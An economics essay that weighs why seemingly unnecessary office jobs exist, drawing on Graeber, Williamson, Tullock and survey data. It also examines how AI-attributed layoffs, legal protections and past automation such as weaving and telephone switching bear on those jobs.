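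The doubling depends on a legislature that can't ask for a smaller programme or compare agencies, but real legislatures can do both. Officials' pay is also only loosely related to their budgets. Niskanen later decided that officials care mainly about what is left of the budget after necessary costs, which brings his theory closer to Williamson's.

### Graeber's retinues

Graeber began the current debate with a magazine essay in 2013, which he expanded into the book *Bullshit Jobs* (2018). In the book, he adds to the definition that the employee has to pretend the job is worthwhile, and he distinguishes five types.

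| Type | Why the job exists, according to Graeber | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flunkies | Subordinates make a superior look important | A receptionist in an office with few visitors |
| Goons | Rivals employ them too | Corporate lawyers, lobbyists |
| Duct tapers | Coping with a fault seems easier than fixing it | A clerk who copies data between two systems that don't connect |
| Box tickers | A record that something happened comes to matter more than whether it did | Staff who compile reports that nobody reads |
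| Taskmasters | Large hierarchies create supervisors | A manager of people who don't need managing |

These reasons could apply in any period, but Graeber wanted to explain why he thought such jobs were multiplying. He accepts that a manufacturer in a competitive market has no reason to hire useless staff. But he argues that large organisations now make less of their money by producing things, and more from fees, interest and other payments the law entitles them to collect. A medieval lord took a share of the peasants' harvest and spent it on retainers, who displayed his rank and kept his allies loyal. Graeber thinks executives use this kind of income to hire staff for much the same reasons, and that those staff then acquire staff of their own. He calls this *managerial feudalism*.

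Much of his evidence comes from people who wrote to him. One of them, Simon, analysed procedures at a series of large banks and estimated that one bank did not need 80 percent of its 60,000 employees. He once wrote a program to solve a security problem for 5 percent of what the bank was paying 25 people to do the same work by hand. All 25 were in the meeting where he presented it, and the reception was hostile. The bank never acted on that proposal or any of his others.

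The story is good evidence that managers sometimes protect jobs that software could do. But Simon's 80 percent includes both those jobs and jobs that nobody needed, and a clerk whom software could replace may still be processing payments that customers want. Rupert, another bank employee in the book, thinks banking adds no value but also describes it as generally lean.

Managerial feudalism doesn't fully explain jobs that look unnecessary either, because a bank that earns its money from fees still makes more profit with fewer staff. Graeber's account therefore needs something like Williamson's, in which managers decide how much of the money to spend on staff and shareholders fail to stop them.

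In some of Graeber's cases the useless work is itself profitable. A former employee told him that an accountancy firm, hired by a British bank to compensate customers for mis-sold insurance, deliberately trained its staff badly so that they would get cases wrong and the bank would have to extend the contract. Profit easily explains why the firm hired these people. The bank's behaviour is harder to explain, but it probably kept paying because it could not easily check the work and few other firms could have taken it on.

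### Hiring because the other side does

Firms can also employ people whose efforts cancel each other out. Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, argued in his 2018 lecture *Capitalism in the Age of Robots* that a growing share of work is like this. His examples include hackers and the experts who keep them out, opposing lawyers, and much advertising and financial trading. Each side gains from this contest spending even if the two sides together do not.

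A standard model by the economist Gordon Tullock predicts how much rivals will spend trying to beat each other. Suppose two firms are in court over $10 million, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on lawyers. Each will spend $2.5 million. If one firm cut its spending to $1.25 million, its chance of winning would fall from a half to a third, so it would save $1.25 million but lose about $1.67 million on average. If both halved their spending, their odds would stay the same and each would save $1.25 million, but neither can risk cutting alone. With ten equal rivals for the same prize, total spending rises from $5 million to $9 million.

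So the amount of work depends on the size of the prize and the number of rivals, not on how much the contest produces. Competition doesn't remove these jobs, because a firm that dismisses its lawyers loses the case.

Graeber argues that if a research funder accepts only one application in ten, the work on the other nine is wasted. He cites an estimate that European universities spend about 1.4 billion euros a year on failed applications. He also quotes Owen, who works in television "development", where small teams think up programmes and pitch them to broadcasters. Owen estimates that the average team sells one show every three or four months, but he had not sold any himself for four years.

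Contests usually produce something, though. A lawsuit settles a dispute, an advertisement may tell buyers about a better product, and a funder with ten applications can choose the best. Only the spending that both sides could drop without making the result worse is wasted, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

### Rules, audits and liability

Firms sometimes employ people because they need proof that a task was done more than they need its results. Suppose a bank has a one in twenty chance each year of a $100 million fine for handling a criminal's money, but can avoid the fine by showing the regulator that it made thorough checks. The bank should be willing to spend up to $5 million a year on the checks, enough to employ 40 people at $125,000 each, even if the checks never catch a criminal.

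Irene, one of Graeber's informants, did this kind of work at several investment banks. She says contractors in places such as Bermuda and Mauritius checked whether clients complied with the rules and always approved them. Because a perfect record would look suspicious, a quality-control team found typing errors in her paperwork, a metrics team counted the errors, and everyone met each week to argue about which ones were real.

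The economists Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang estimated in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2022) that firms spent an average of 1.34 percent of their wage bills on complying with regulations between 2002 and 2014. They combined records of the occupations in each workplace with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. The same share of today's payroll jobs would be about 2 million. The estimate doesn't cover paperwork that firms impose on themselves, which is a large part of what Graeber means by box ticking. Some compliance work also prevents fraud, accidents and pollution, so not all of these jobs are useless.

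Politicians may also protect office jobs on purpose. Graeber quotes Barack Obama explaining why he wanted to keep private health insurance in the US. Obama said a single public insurer would save on paperwork, but the paperwork represented "one million, two million, three million jobs", and he asked where those people would go. Graeber treats this as close to a confession. The quote does show that Obama was thinking about job losses, but he had other reasons to avoid a fight with the insurance industry.

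### Staff kept in reserve

People can be idle for most of the year and still be worth their pay. If failures cost a firm $50,000 an hour, an engineer who is busy only twice a year, but shortens a failure by four hours each time, saves the firm $400,000 for a salary of $120,000. Fire brigades and intensive-care wards are staffed on the same principle.

Firms also keep people through slack periods because dismissing and replacing them is expensive, a practice economists call *labour hoarding*. This may explain Sammartino's idle months better than his own theory of little empires. His employers had cut the marketing budget to meet a year's profit target, and would need brand managers again when the budget was restored.

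Sammartino also points out that only an estimated 34 to 43 percent of the workforce were in essential industries during the pandemic. But this measures what a country can't do without for a few months. A country can also manage without architects or pension administrators for that long, though people would notice their absence later.

### Useful work that looks useless

The Economist replied to Graeber's essay within two days, and his book quotes the reply at length. The reply argued that modern products depend on long supply chains and elaborate systems of finance and distribution. "This complexity is what makes us rich", it said, but somebody has to manage the complexity, and the efficient way is to split that work into small, specialised tasks. A clerk who reconciles shipping records is like a worker who fits one bolt to every car. Neither sees the finished product, and both may be bored,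 but making and selling the product depends on their work.

Godin similarly compares many corporate jobs to a ship's ballast, which seems like dead weight but keeps the ship steady. Even Sammartino's evidence can support this view. A colleague told him that little of what head office did mattered, because the company was "riding the work that was done years ago". That earlier work may well have seemed pointless at the time.

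Simon's account of the bank fits too. Most of the staff he met knew which menu option to choose and what to type, but not why. We would expect this if the work were useless, but also if it were useful and divided into small tasks.

Graeber thinks American universities refute both the explanation based on complexity and the one based on regulation. Between 1985 and 2005, enrolments rose by 56 percent and teaching staff by 50 percent, but administrators increased by 85 percent and their support staff by 240 percent. He argues that teaching had not become several times more complicated. Between 1975 and 2005, the number of administrators and managers rose by 135 percent at private colleges and 66 percent at public ones. If government were the cause, he would expect faster growth at the public colleges.

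The figures make it hard to believe that complexity or regulation explains all the extra administrators, but they are less decisive than Graeber suggests. Universities took on more work besides teaching, such as computing, counselling and managing research contracts, and federal rules on student aid and discrimination apply to most private colleges too. Private colleges also compete hard for students and donors, so they may have hired some of the extra administrators because rival colleges had them.

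### What do workers say about their own jobs?

Graeber argued that nobody can measure a job's social value directly, so we should trust the judgement of the person doing the job. His main statistical evidence was a 2015 YouGov poll that asked British workers whether their job made a meaningful contribution to the world. According to Workplace Insight, 37 percent of just over 900 respondents said no, 50 percent said yes and 13 percent were unsure. A Dutch survey found a similar figure, 40 percent. YouGov's *One quarter of Americans think their jobs are meaningless* (2015) gives a lower figure for Americans, 24 percent.

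Graeber then argued that more than half of all work might be useless. If 37 percent of jobs are bullshit and 37 percent of the rest exist to support them, such as cleaning a useless company's office, the total is about 60 percent. But many people in those supporting jobs told pollsters that their work was worthwhile, so counting their jobs as useless contradicts Graeber's rule that workers are the best judges of their own work.

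A contribution "to the world" is also a high standard. A shop assistant may be sure that customers need the shop and still answer no. When YouGov (2024) repeated the poll with 5,889 British workers, 33 percent said their job made no meaningful contribution. Graeber considers retail workers useful, but 53 percent of them said this, the same share as in financial services. In medicine and health, the share was 13 percent.

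The figures are much lower when workers are asked whether their job is useful. *Socially Useless Jobs*, by Dur and van Lent, uses four waves of an international survey covering more than 100,000 workers in 47 countries. In the 2015 wave, which covered 27,000 workers in 37 countries, 8 percent disagreed that their job was useful to society, and another 17 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. In the private sector, 11 percent considered their job useless, compared with 3 percent in the public sector.

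Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, tested Graeber's claims on nearly 30,000 employees surveyed in 2015 in the 28 countries then in the EU. Only 4.8 percent said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work. Zhou, Davies and colleagues, in *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, put the same question to 5,465 people in the UK in 2023 and 2024, and about 5 percent answered "rarely" or "never".

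The sociologist Simon Walo studied the answers 1,811 Americans gave in 2015 about how often they felt they were doing useful work and having a positive impact on community and society. According to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*, 19 percent said rarely or never.

| Survey | Workers | What the question was about | Share answering negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
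| YouGov, Britain, 2015 | about 900 | Meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2024 | 5,889 | Meaningful contribution to the world | 33% |
| Walo, US, 2015 | 1,811 | Positive impact on society and useful work | 19% |
| Dur and van Lent, 37 countries, 2015 | 27,000 | Useful to society | 8% |
| Soffia and colleagues, EU, 2015 | 29,784 | Feeling of doing useful work | 4.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues, UK, 2023–24 | 5,465 | Feeling of doing useful work | about 5% |

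Surveys of British workers produced figures of 33 percent and 5 percent at almost the same time, so most of the variation must come from the questions. Graeber defines such a job as completely pointless or harmful, which is closer to the questions about usefulness. If those questions are the right measure, his figure is at least four times too high.

### Which of Graeber's claims fail?

These data don't support his claim that useless jobs are multiplying. In the EU, the share of employees who felt useless fell from about 7 percent in 2005 to 5.5 percent in 2010 and 4.8 percent in 2015. Dur and van Lent at first reported no clear trend. *Corrigendum* (Dur and van Lent, 2019) fixes a coding error and reaches the same conclusion, with revised figures of 12 percent in 1989 and 10 percent in 2005.

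Soffia and colleagues found that among British workers under 30, 7.2 percent of graduates felt their work was useless, compared with 14.6 percent of non-graduates. This seems to count against Graeber's view that student debt pushed graduates into useless jobs.

The evidence on occupations is more mixed. Graeber (2013), in *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs*, doubted that he had ever met a corporate lawyer who didn't think the job was bullshit. In the EU data, only 1.3 percent of legal, social and cultural professionals and 1.9 percent of business and administration professionals felt useless, compared with 8.1 percent of cleaners, 9.7 percent of refuse collectors and similar workers, and 15.2 percent of labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. Graeber had used cleaners and refuse collectors as examples of people whose work is obviously needed.

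Walo's results are more favourable to him. Walo compared workers with equally routine jobs, equal freedom at work and equally good managers. Those in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to call their work useless, while managers were 1.9 times as likely and office assistants 1.6 times. Lawyers showed no clear difference. Walo also allowed for alienation, self-employment and demographic differences (PsyPost, 2023).

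These findings don't necessarily conflict. Labourers may feel useless because their work is monotonous and nobody listens to them, while finance workers feel useless more often than we would expect given their pleasant conditions. Dur and van Lent found both patterns in their 2015 data, with figures above 14 percent for finance managers and for professionals in sales, marketing and public relations, and close to 14 percent for assemblers and machine operators. But Walo had fewer than 90 respondents per occupation on average, and the survey question and country were different, so the comparison with Europe is loose.

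Graeber was right that people suffer when they think their work is useless. On a standard scale of wellbeing from 0 to 100, British workers who felt useless averaged 49, compared with 65 for those who felt useful. Unhappiness may also lead some people to underrate how useful their jobs are.

Dur and van Lent tested some of the causes described in this section. Factory workers were no more likely to feel useless in countries with worse-managed factories, though the data covered only 14 countries. Strict laws against dismissal made no difference. The share of workers who felt useless was slightly higher when economies were weak, as we would expect if employers hoard labour, but that estimate relied partly on the survey waves that Dur and van Lent later had to correct.

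### Feeling useless and being useless

A refuse collector can feel useless even though the work helps prevent epidemics. Zhou and colleagues found that 44 percent of workers with strongly supportive managers always felt they were doing useful work, compared with 19 percent of those with unsupportive managers. The jobs probably didn't differ that much in value. In Dur and van Lent's survey, firefighters almost never called their work useless, though they spend much of their time waiting.

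Workers can also overestimate how much their work benefits society. A lawyer who wins a client $10 million has good reason to feel useful, even if the case only moved the money from one company to another. An inspector in Niskanen's oversized agency carries out real inspections and may never suspect that half of them cost more than they are worth.

Whether a job is discretionary depends on what the payer would lose by dropping it, not on how the worker feels about it or how much it benefits society. A personal assistant with nothing to do has a discretionary job, even if they are happy in it. A bank's compliance officer may be miserable, but the job usually isn't discretionary because the bank could lose its licence without one. The surveys therefore can't be used to count discretionary jobs, or even to set an upper limit on their number.

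### Who bears the cost, and for how many jobs?

Only the compliance figure below starts from a published estimate. The others rest on assumptions about the US workforce, and the one for spare capacity is little more than a guess. Managers and office workers hold roughly a quarter of jobs, and 10 to 20 percent of these workers might be surplus. Government employs about 15 percent of workers. About half of those work in education, and a tenth of the others might be surplus. People in law, marketing, brokerage, security and the armed forces make up perhaps a tenth of the workforce, and one to two thirds of their effort might cancel out.

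| Explanation | Who decides | Who bears the cost | Plausible share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who value staff | Managers | Shareholders, or customers where competition is weak | 2–5% |
| Oversized public agencies | Officials and legislators | Taxpayers | under 1% |
| Contest spending | Each rival | Customers and clients; taxpayers for arms | 3–7% |
| Rules, audits and liability | Firms, under pressure from regulators and courts | Mostly customers | 1–3% |
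| Spare capacity | Managers and public services | Customers and taxpayers | 1–2% |

The total is somewhere between 7 and 18 percent, or less if some jobs fall under two headings. The table has no row for the complexity explanation because that explanation would lower the other figures. If The Economist is right, many jobs that look unnecessary are part of ordinary production.

A payer also can't simply drop most of these jobs. A single firm can't give up its lawyers or compliance staff without losing to a rival or a regulator, and a hospital can't safely give up its reserve staff. Only the jobs in the first two rows, between 3 and 10 million in America, are strictly discretionary. They last as long as managers want them and somebody else is willing to pay, while the jobs of lawyers and compliance officers depend on what rivals and regulators do. This difference matters a good deal once AI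 can do the work.

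## Would AI remove these bureaucratic jobs?

Sammartino argues that a better machine does not threaten unnecessary work. This holds for an assistant who has nothing to do, but most surplus staff probably do some useful work, which makes them more vulnerable to AI.

In the example of Williamson's theory, the manager employs seven analysts at $80,000 each and will accept a loss of up to $30,000 a year on each extra one. If software could do an analyst's work for $1,000 a year, keeping an analyst would cost the company $79,000 a year more than using the software, so the manager would let all seven go. AI might make the company rich enough for the manager to waste more of its money, but to keep the analysts, the manager would have to accept a loss of $79,000 on each one instead of $30,000.

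### Do owners want employees at all?

Daniel Miessler, a security specialist who has worked at Apple and Robinhood, thinks owners would rather employ nobody, as Lichtenberg reported in *‘The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero’* (2026). In *The Bubble Is Labor* (2025), he argues that companies hire people only because their founders can't do all the work themselves, and will stop as soon as they can. He concedes that some companies enjoy working with people and helping them develop, but doubts there are enough such companies to sustain the workforce.

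This fits a founder, who spends their own money, better than a large company, where managers spend the shareholders' money. Employers also don't seem to be as eager as Miessler expects. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of how much white-collar work AI could automate. The employers raised their estimates, but they expected their staff to get more done rather than planning correspondingly fewer hires. Their plans might change if they had a machine that could do entire jobs.

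Miessler could still be right about the long run, because many discretionary jobs depend on productive ones. A marketing director has a budget for an assistant because the company needs marketing. If AI lets the owner run the marketing without a director, nobody is left who wants the assistant.

### Cuts that didn't need AI

Since 2022, owners and politicians have eliminated many office jobs without machines ready to do the work. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half the staff a week later, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April 2023 he told the BBC that the company's staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. The site kept running, though it failed more often, and within days of the first cuts the company had asked dozens of people to return.

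In July 2023 Musk said that Twitter's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Some advertisers left because of Musk's conduct, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from dismissing the people who moderated posts and looked after advertisers. The cuts show that Twitter could run its website with a fifth of its staff, but they don't show that the other employees were useless. They also show that those employees had little protection once the company belonged to someone who wanted them gone and had borrowed about $13 billion to buy it.

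The US government's civilian workforce, including the postal service, shrank by 327,000, or about 11 percent, between October 2024 and January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. About 154,000 people accepted an offer of several months' pay to resign. The Trump administration also dismissed many recent hires, who were the easiest to remove, without checking whether their jobs were necessary. It dismissed several hundred people from the agency that maintains nuclear weapons, then reversed most of those dismissals within days. Total federal spending kept rising, since civilian pay is only about a twentieth of it.

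These cuts then slowed sharply. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of job cuts that employers announce, lists 23,794 in government in the first eleven months of 2026, down 92 percent from the same months of 2025. Non-profits, which often depend on government grants, announced 22,487 cuts, compared with 5,640 in all of 2024. Many of their clients presumably needed them as much as before, but the non-profits had lost funding.

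Technology companies have been removing managers. In 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained about "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings" and told each division to raise its ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15 percent. Google said in August 2025 that it had 35 percent fewer managers of very small teams than a year earlier, though many of the former managers had stayed on as non-managers. Mark Zuckerberg thought Meta had too many "managers managing managers", and the company cut its workforce by 22 percent during 2023, from 86,482 to 67,317. Its profit rose by 69 percent that year, largely because advertising recovered, and by the end of 2024 its workforce had grown to 74,067. This is roughly what Williamson's theory predicts, since Meta cut staff after a bad year and hired again after a good one.

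### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger also records the reasons employers give for job cuts. Employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts announced in 2025, or 4.5 percent, according to Fortune (2026). In the first eleven months of 2026, they cited it for 142,393 cuts, or 21 percent, as Giella reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). By November, insurers and makers of consumer products had joined technology firms in citing AI.

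But employers announced 41 percent fewer cuts overall than in the same months of 2025. Excluding government, the total still fell by more than a fifth. AI may have been replacing people while other causes of layoffs eased, or employers may have started to blame AI for cuts they would once have explained differently. Either way, employers attributed only about 13,000 cuts a month to AI. Klein notes that about 5 million Americans leave or lose a job every month.

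Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count relies on employers' own explanations, and employers have reasons to blame AI. Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that blaming AI is mostly a way to please investors, because it makes a layoff look forward-looking when the real cause is weak demand or earlier over-hiring (quoted by NewsNation). The following month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said there was some "AI washing" and some real displacement, in unknown proportions (Fortune, 2026). Some firms also seem to be cutting staff to pay for AI, according to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford review of the evidence. In that case, people are losing their jobs because of AI even though it isn't doing their work.

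Employers have said much less about AI on official forms. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies reporting mass layoffs to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed reports in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had talked about adopting AI (HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026)). Amazon had announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 while increasing its investment in AI, but Jassy said days later that the reason was its culture, not AI, at least for now.

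Companies may have left the boxes blank even when AI played a part, because the form doesn't make clear whether they have to answer, or whether AI counts if it was only one of several causes. A confidential survey is probably more reliable. In August 2026 the New York Fed asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey about the previous six months. Of the service firms that used AI, 4 percent had laid off workers because of it, 15 percent had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13 percent had hired more (New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026)). These are shares of firms, so they don't measure how many people gained or lost work.

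### What the reversals mean

Some employers cut jobs too early. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60 percent said they had reduced staff in anticipation of AI. The research firm Forrester found that 55 percent of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. It expects them to reverse half of those layoffs quietly, by hiring abroad or at lower pay, as Stan writes in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (2026).

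Ford is the best-known case. It had relied increasingly on automated quality checks, and over three years it hired, promoted or brought back about 350 experienced engineers to find faults the checks had missed. Its chief executive put the savings on warranties and recalls at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026).

A survey by the assessment company SHL must overstate how often employers replace workers with AI and then ask them to come back. Of 1,029 employed Americans, 19.1 percent said this had happened to them. SHL conducted the survey online, as SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes. The same share of all American employees would be about 30 million people, but employers attributed fewer than 200,000 announced cuts to AI in 2025 and 2026 combined. Many layoffs go unannounced, but not enough to explain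 the difference, so many respondents must have understood the question loosely.

Reversals are also poor evidence that discretionary jobs are safe. Ford needed its engineers because they prevented expensive faults, so their return supports the view that AI can't yet do every task in a job. A company that dismisses an idle brand manager may never notice the difference, so it would have no reason to rehire them.

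For the same reason, talk about AI can threaten discretionary jobs more than AI itself does. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that companies are 75 percent overstaffed and that AI gives them a "silver bullet excuse" to cut staff, according to a Fortune headline that SIEPR cites. The figure is only an opinion. But an executive who has put off an unpopular cut for years may find it easier to make when investors expect one, even if the AI doesn't work.

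### Computing budgets as a status symbol

Godin's prediction that executives will take pride in small workforces would be more likely to come true if they could show off something other than staff. A director with $800,000 could pay for ten assistants, or for two assistants and $640,000 of computing. If the computing impresses the director's colleagues more, eight assistants lose their jobs, whether or not the computing produces anything useful.

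There are signs of this already. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", in which companies track how much AI their employees use and penalise those who don't use up their allowance of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. *Human Resources Director* reports that Amazon staff started gaming an internal leaderboard of AI use. An employee who runs pointless queries to climb a leaderboard is doing a new kind of box-ticking, but still has a job. Imas is more worried that layoffs could become a similar signal. He told Patel that if firms that don't lay people off come to look out of date, they may copy the layoffs even when doing so leaves them worse off.

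This probably hasn't gone far yet. In the New York Fed's survey, three quarters of service firms called their spending on AI minimal to modest, and only about 5 percent called it a major strategic investment. A computing budget is also an imperfect substitute for subordinates, who can back a director up in a meeting or take the blame for a failed project.

### When both sides have AI

Lawyers and marketers whose work mostly cancels out a rival's are in a different position, because their employers need the output as long as the rival keeps producing it. AI raises the output of both sides. In Tullock's model, if AI made legal work ten times cheaper, the two firms in court over $10 million would each buy ten times as much of it and still spend $2.5 million.

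The contest therefore continues, but the firms may employ far fewer people. Suppose two firms each used to employ ten lawyers at $250,000 each. If each firm now spends four fifths of that money on AI companies, it can pay for only two lawyers. Sixteen lawyers have lost their work, and neither firm's chance of winning has changed.

Cheaper legal work would also make more disputes worth fighting. Few people would spend $25,000 on fees to recover $20,000, but many might spend $2,500. If the number of cases rose fivefold, there would be work for as many lawyers as before. Some disputes may also depend on something only people can supply, such as a barrister's rapport with a jury. The two sides would then bid for the best barristers, which might raise a few people's pay more than employment.

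Applicants and employers already use AI against each other in hiring. Giella describes applicants who use it to tailor their CVs and employers who use it to reject applicants before anyone reads their CVs. Each side has more reason to use AI because the other does, and much of the extra spending presumably goes to software companies instead of recruiters.

### New paperwork

AI also creates office work. SIEPR reports that doctors have to check the notes AI systems write for them because the notes are occasionally wrong. Many firms in the New York Fed's survey were training employees to verify AI output. This work is productive, and there will be less of it if AI makes fewer mistakes, unless customers or regulators insist on the checks anyway.

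Governments are adding to the paperwork. A California law signed on 30 September 2026 requires employers to disclose more when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff (Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*). A New York bill that was awaiting the governor's signature in August would have private employers report how AI is affecting their workforces (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). Somebody has to take responsibility for these reports, but AI can write much of them, so they may not create many jobs.

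### Jobs that the law reserves for people

Some rules require a person to do the work, regardless of what AI can do. US airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional may refuse an insurance claim on the grounds that the treatment isn't medically necessary, though insurers can use AI to help with the decision.

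These two rules protect very different numbers of jobs. If airlines double their flights, they need about twice as many pilots. Suppose an insurer has 30,000 claims a year that a doctor must decide, at 20 minutes each. That is 10,000 hours of work, or between five and six full-time jobs. If AI prepares the files so well that the doctor needs only two minutes for each, the work takes 1,000 hours, and the insurer can obey the law with one part-time doctor. A rule that requires somebody's signature may therefore preserve a profession without protecting most of the jobs in it.

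States have recently both restricted and expanded what AI may do. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000, though licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling. In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system made by Doctronic renew some prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

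Imas and Trammell disagree about how long such protection will last. Imas told Patel that licensing and the need for someone to answer for the work will keep people in jobs such as law, even where clients don't care about the human relationship and the person is no better than the machine. Social Europe's *Why AI might not take your job, just yet* (2023) similarly argued that costs, regulation and culture help decide which jobs disappear. Trammell replied to Imas that these frictions, including the expectation that judges, jurors and legislators will be human, seem "transitional". People have changed their political arrangements many times, from bands of hunter-gatherers to empires, and he expects more efficient systems run by AI to outcompete the others.

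Both views have some historical support. Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new jets, and the flight engineer's job disappeared as airlines retired their older planes. Oregon, on the other hand, banned drivers from filling their own cars in 1951 and kept the ban in most of the state until 2023, decades after self-service had become normal elsewhere. New Jersey has had a similar ban since 1949.

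A rule that lasts seventy years can be transitional in Trammell's sense and still protect everyone now in the job, because seventy years is longer than anyone's career. But a petrol attendant adds only a few cents to the price of a gallon, while a doctor's or lawyer's time is a large part of what patients and clients pay for. Patients and clients therefore have a stronger reason to want the rule changed, and the professions have a stronger reason to defend it. Rules seem most likely to give way where people can't get an appointment, because a machine there takes less work from existing doctors and lawyers.

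## What did earlier automation do to employment?

Few of the jobs that machines have taken over in the past two centuries had a rule like Oregon's to protect them, yet the number of people in work kept growing. To explain how this can happen, *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Technology affects the demand for labour in three ways. The *displacement effect* is the work people lose when machines take over a task. The *productivity effect* is the work they gain because cheaper production lets buyers afford more of this product or of others. The *reinstatement effect* is the work they gain from new tasks that people do better than machines.

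Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, with 100 on each of ten tasks, and machines take over two of the tasks.

| | Tasks people do | Output | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Machines take over two tasks | 8 | 100 | 800 |
| Lower prices raise sales by 10 percent | 8 | 110 | 880 |
| One new task also appears | 9 | 110 | 990 |
| Two new tasks appear instead of one | 10 | 110 | 1,100 |

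Employment ends up slightly lower than before with one new task, and higher with two. Without new tasks, sales would have to rise by 25 percent to bring back all the lost jobs.

The productivity effect is weak when a machine is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these machines "so-so technologies". If a company replaces a receptionist with an automated phone menu that costs nearly as much, the receptionist loses the job and nobody else becomes much richer.

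New tasks don't always keep pace either. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour in the US by 0.48 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement sped up to 0.70 percent a year while the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35 percent. They couldn't observe the tasks, so they inferred these figures from changes in labour's share of each industry's income. Anything else that changed those shares, such as growing monopoly power, could distort the estimates.

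### Food and cloth

About 40 percent of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Over the same period, total employment rose from under 30 million to more than 160 million. Nearly all the new jobs were outside farming, as people shifted their spending in the way Comin and colleagues measured.

Workers moved off the farms slowly, at an average of less than half a percentage point a year. Many farmers could keep farming until they retired, while their children took jobs in factories and offices. Under Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs, people would have five years at most.

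Employment in weaving grew for a long time even as the industry automated. Machines eliminated about 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the US had more factory weavers at the end of the century than in 1830. The economist James Bessen explains this in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) by the price elasticity of demand. Cloth was so expensive in the early nineteenth century that most people owned very few clothes, and they bought much more when the price fell. By the late twentieth century, most people had full wardrobes, so a lower price hardly affected how much they bought.

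Suppose a new loom halves both the labour in a shirt and its price. If a family then buys six shirts instead of two, the industry needs 50 percent more labour to supply it. But a family that was buying 40 shirts might increase that to only 44, and the industry would need 45 percent less. Bessen found that employment in steel and cars also rose and then fell. Imports took some of the later textile jobs, so the decline wasn't entirely due to people having enough clothes.

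If Bessen is right, AI could increase employment at first in industries where people would buy much more at lower prices. Legal services may be one of them. But that growth would probably be temporary, even if machines never learned to do the whole job.

### What happened to telephone operators?

In 1920, operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. An operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a board. Dial telephones let callers work the switches themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) note in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T, which ran most of the network, started using it only in the late 1910s. The company took decades to replace its operators.

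Cities automated their telephone exchanges at different times, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with the local economy. Lawrence, Massachusetts, did so in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did so in 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these differences to study 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had automated by 1940. The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as its exchange was automated. This eliminated about 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, who did most of the operating work.

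Automation hurt the women who already worked as telephone operators. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace those who had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators whose city had changed over were about 4 percentage points less likely to be working than they would otherwise have been, and those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely. Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation. Of 78 displaced operators in a government survey, 18 were back at the telephone company a year later and 33 had found work in other industries. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

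Younger women who entered the labour market afterwards did much better. The share of them in work did not measurably change. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share employed as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points. Women in their early twenties often became secretaries, at similar pay, while teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less.

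The result for younger women is less certain than it sounds. Operators were such a small share of the workforce that the data only weakly rule out a fall in employment as large as the number of operator jobs lost. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no clear fall in wages, but their wage data could have missed a change of up to 10 percent.

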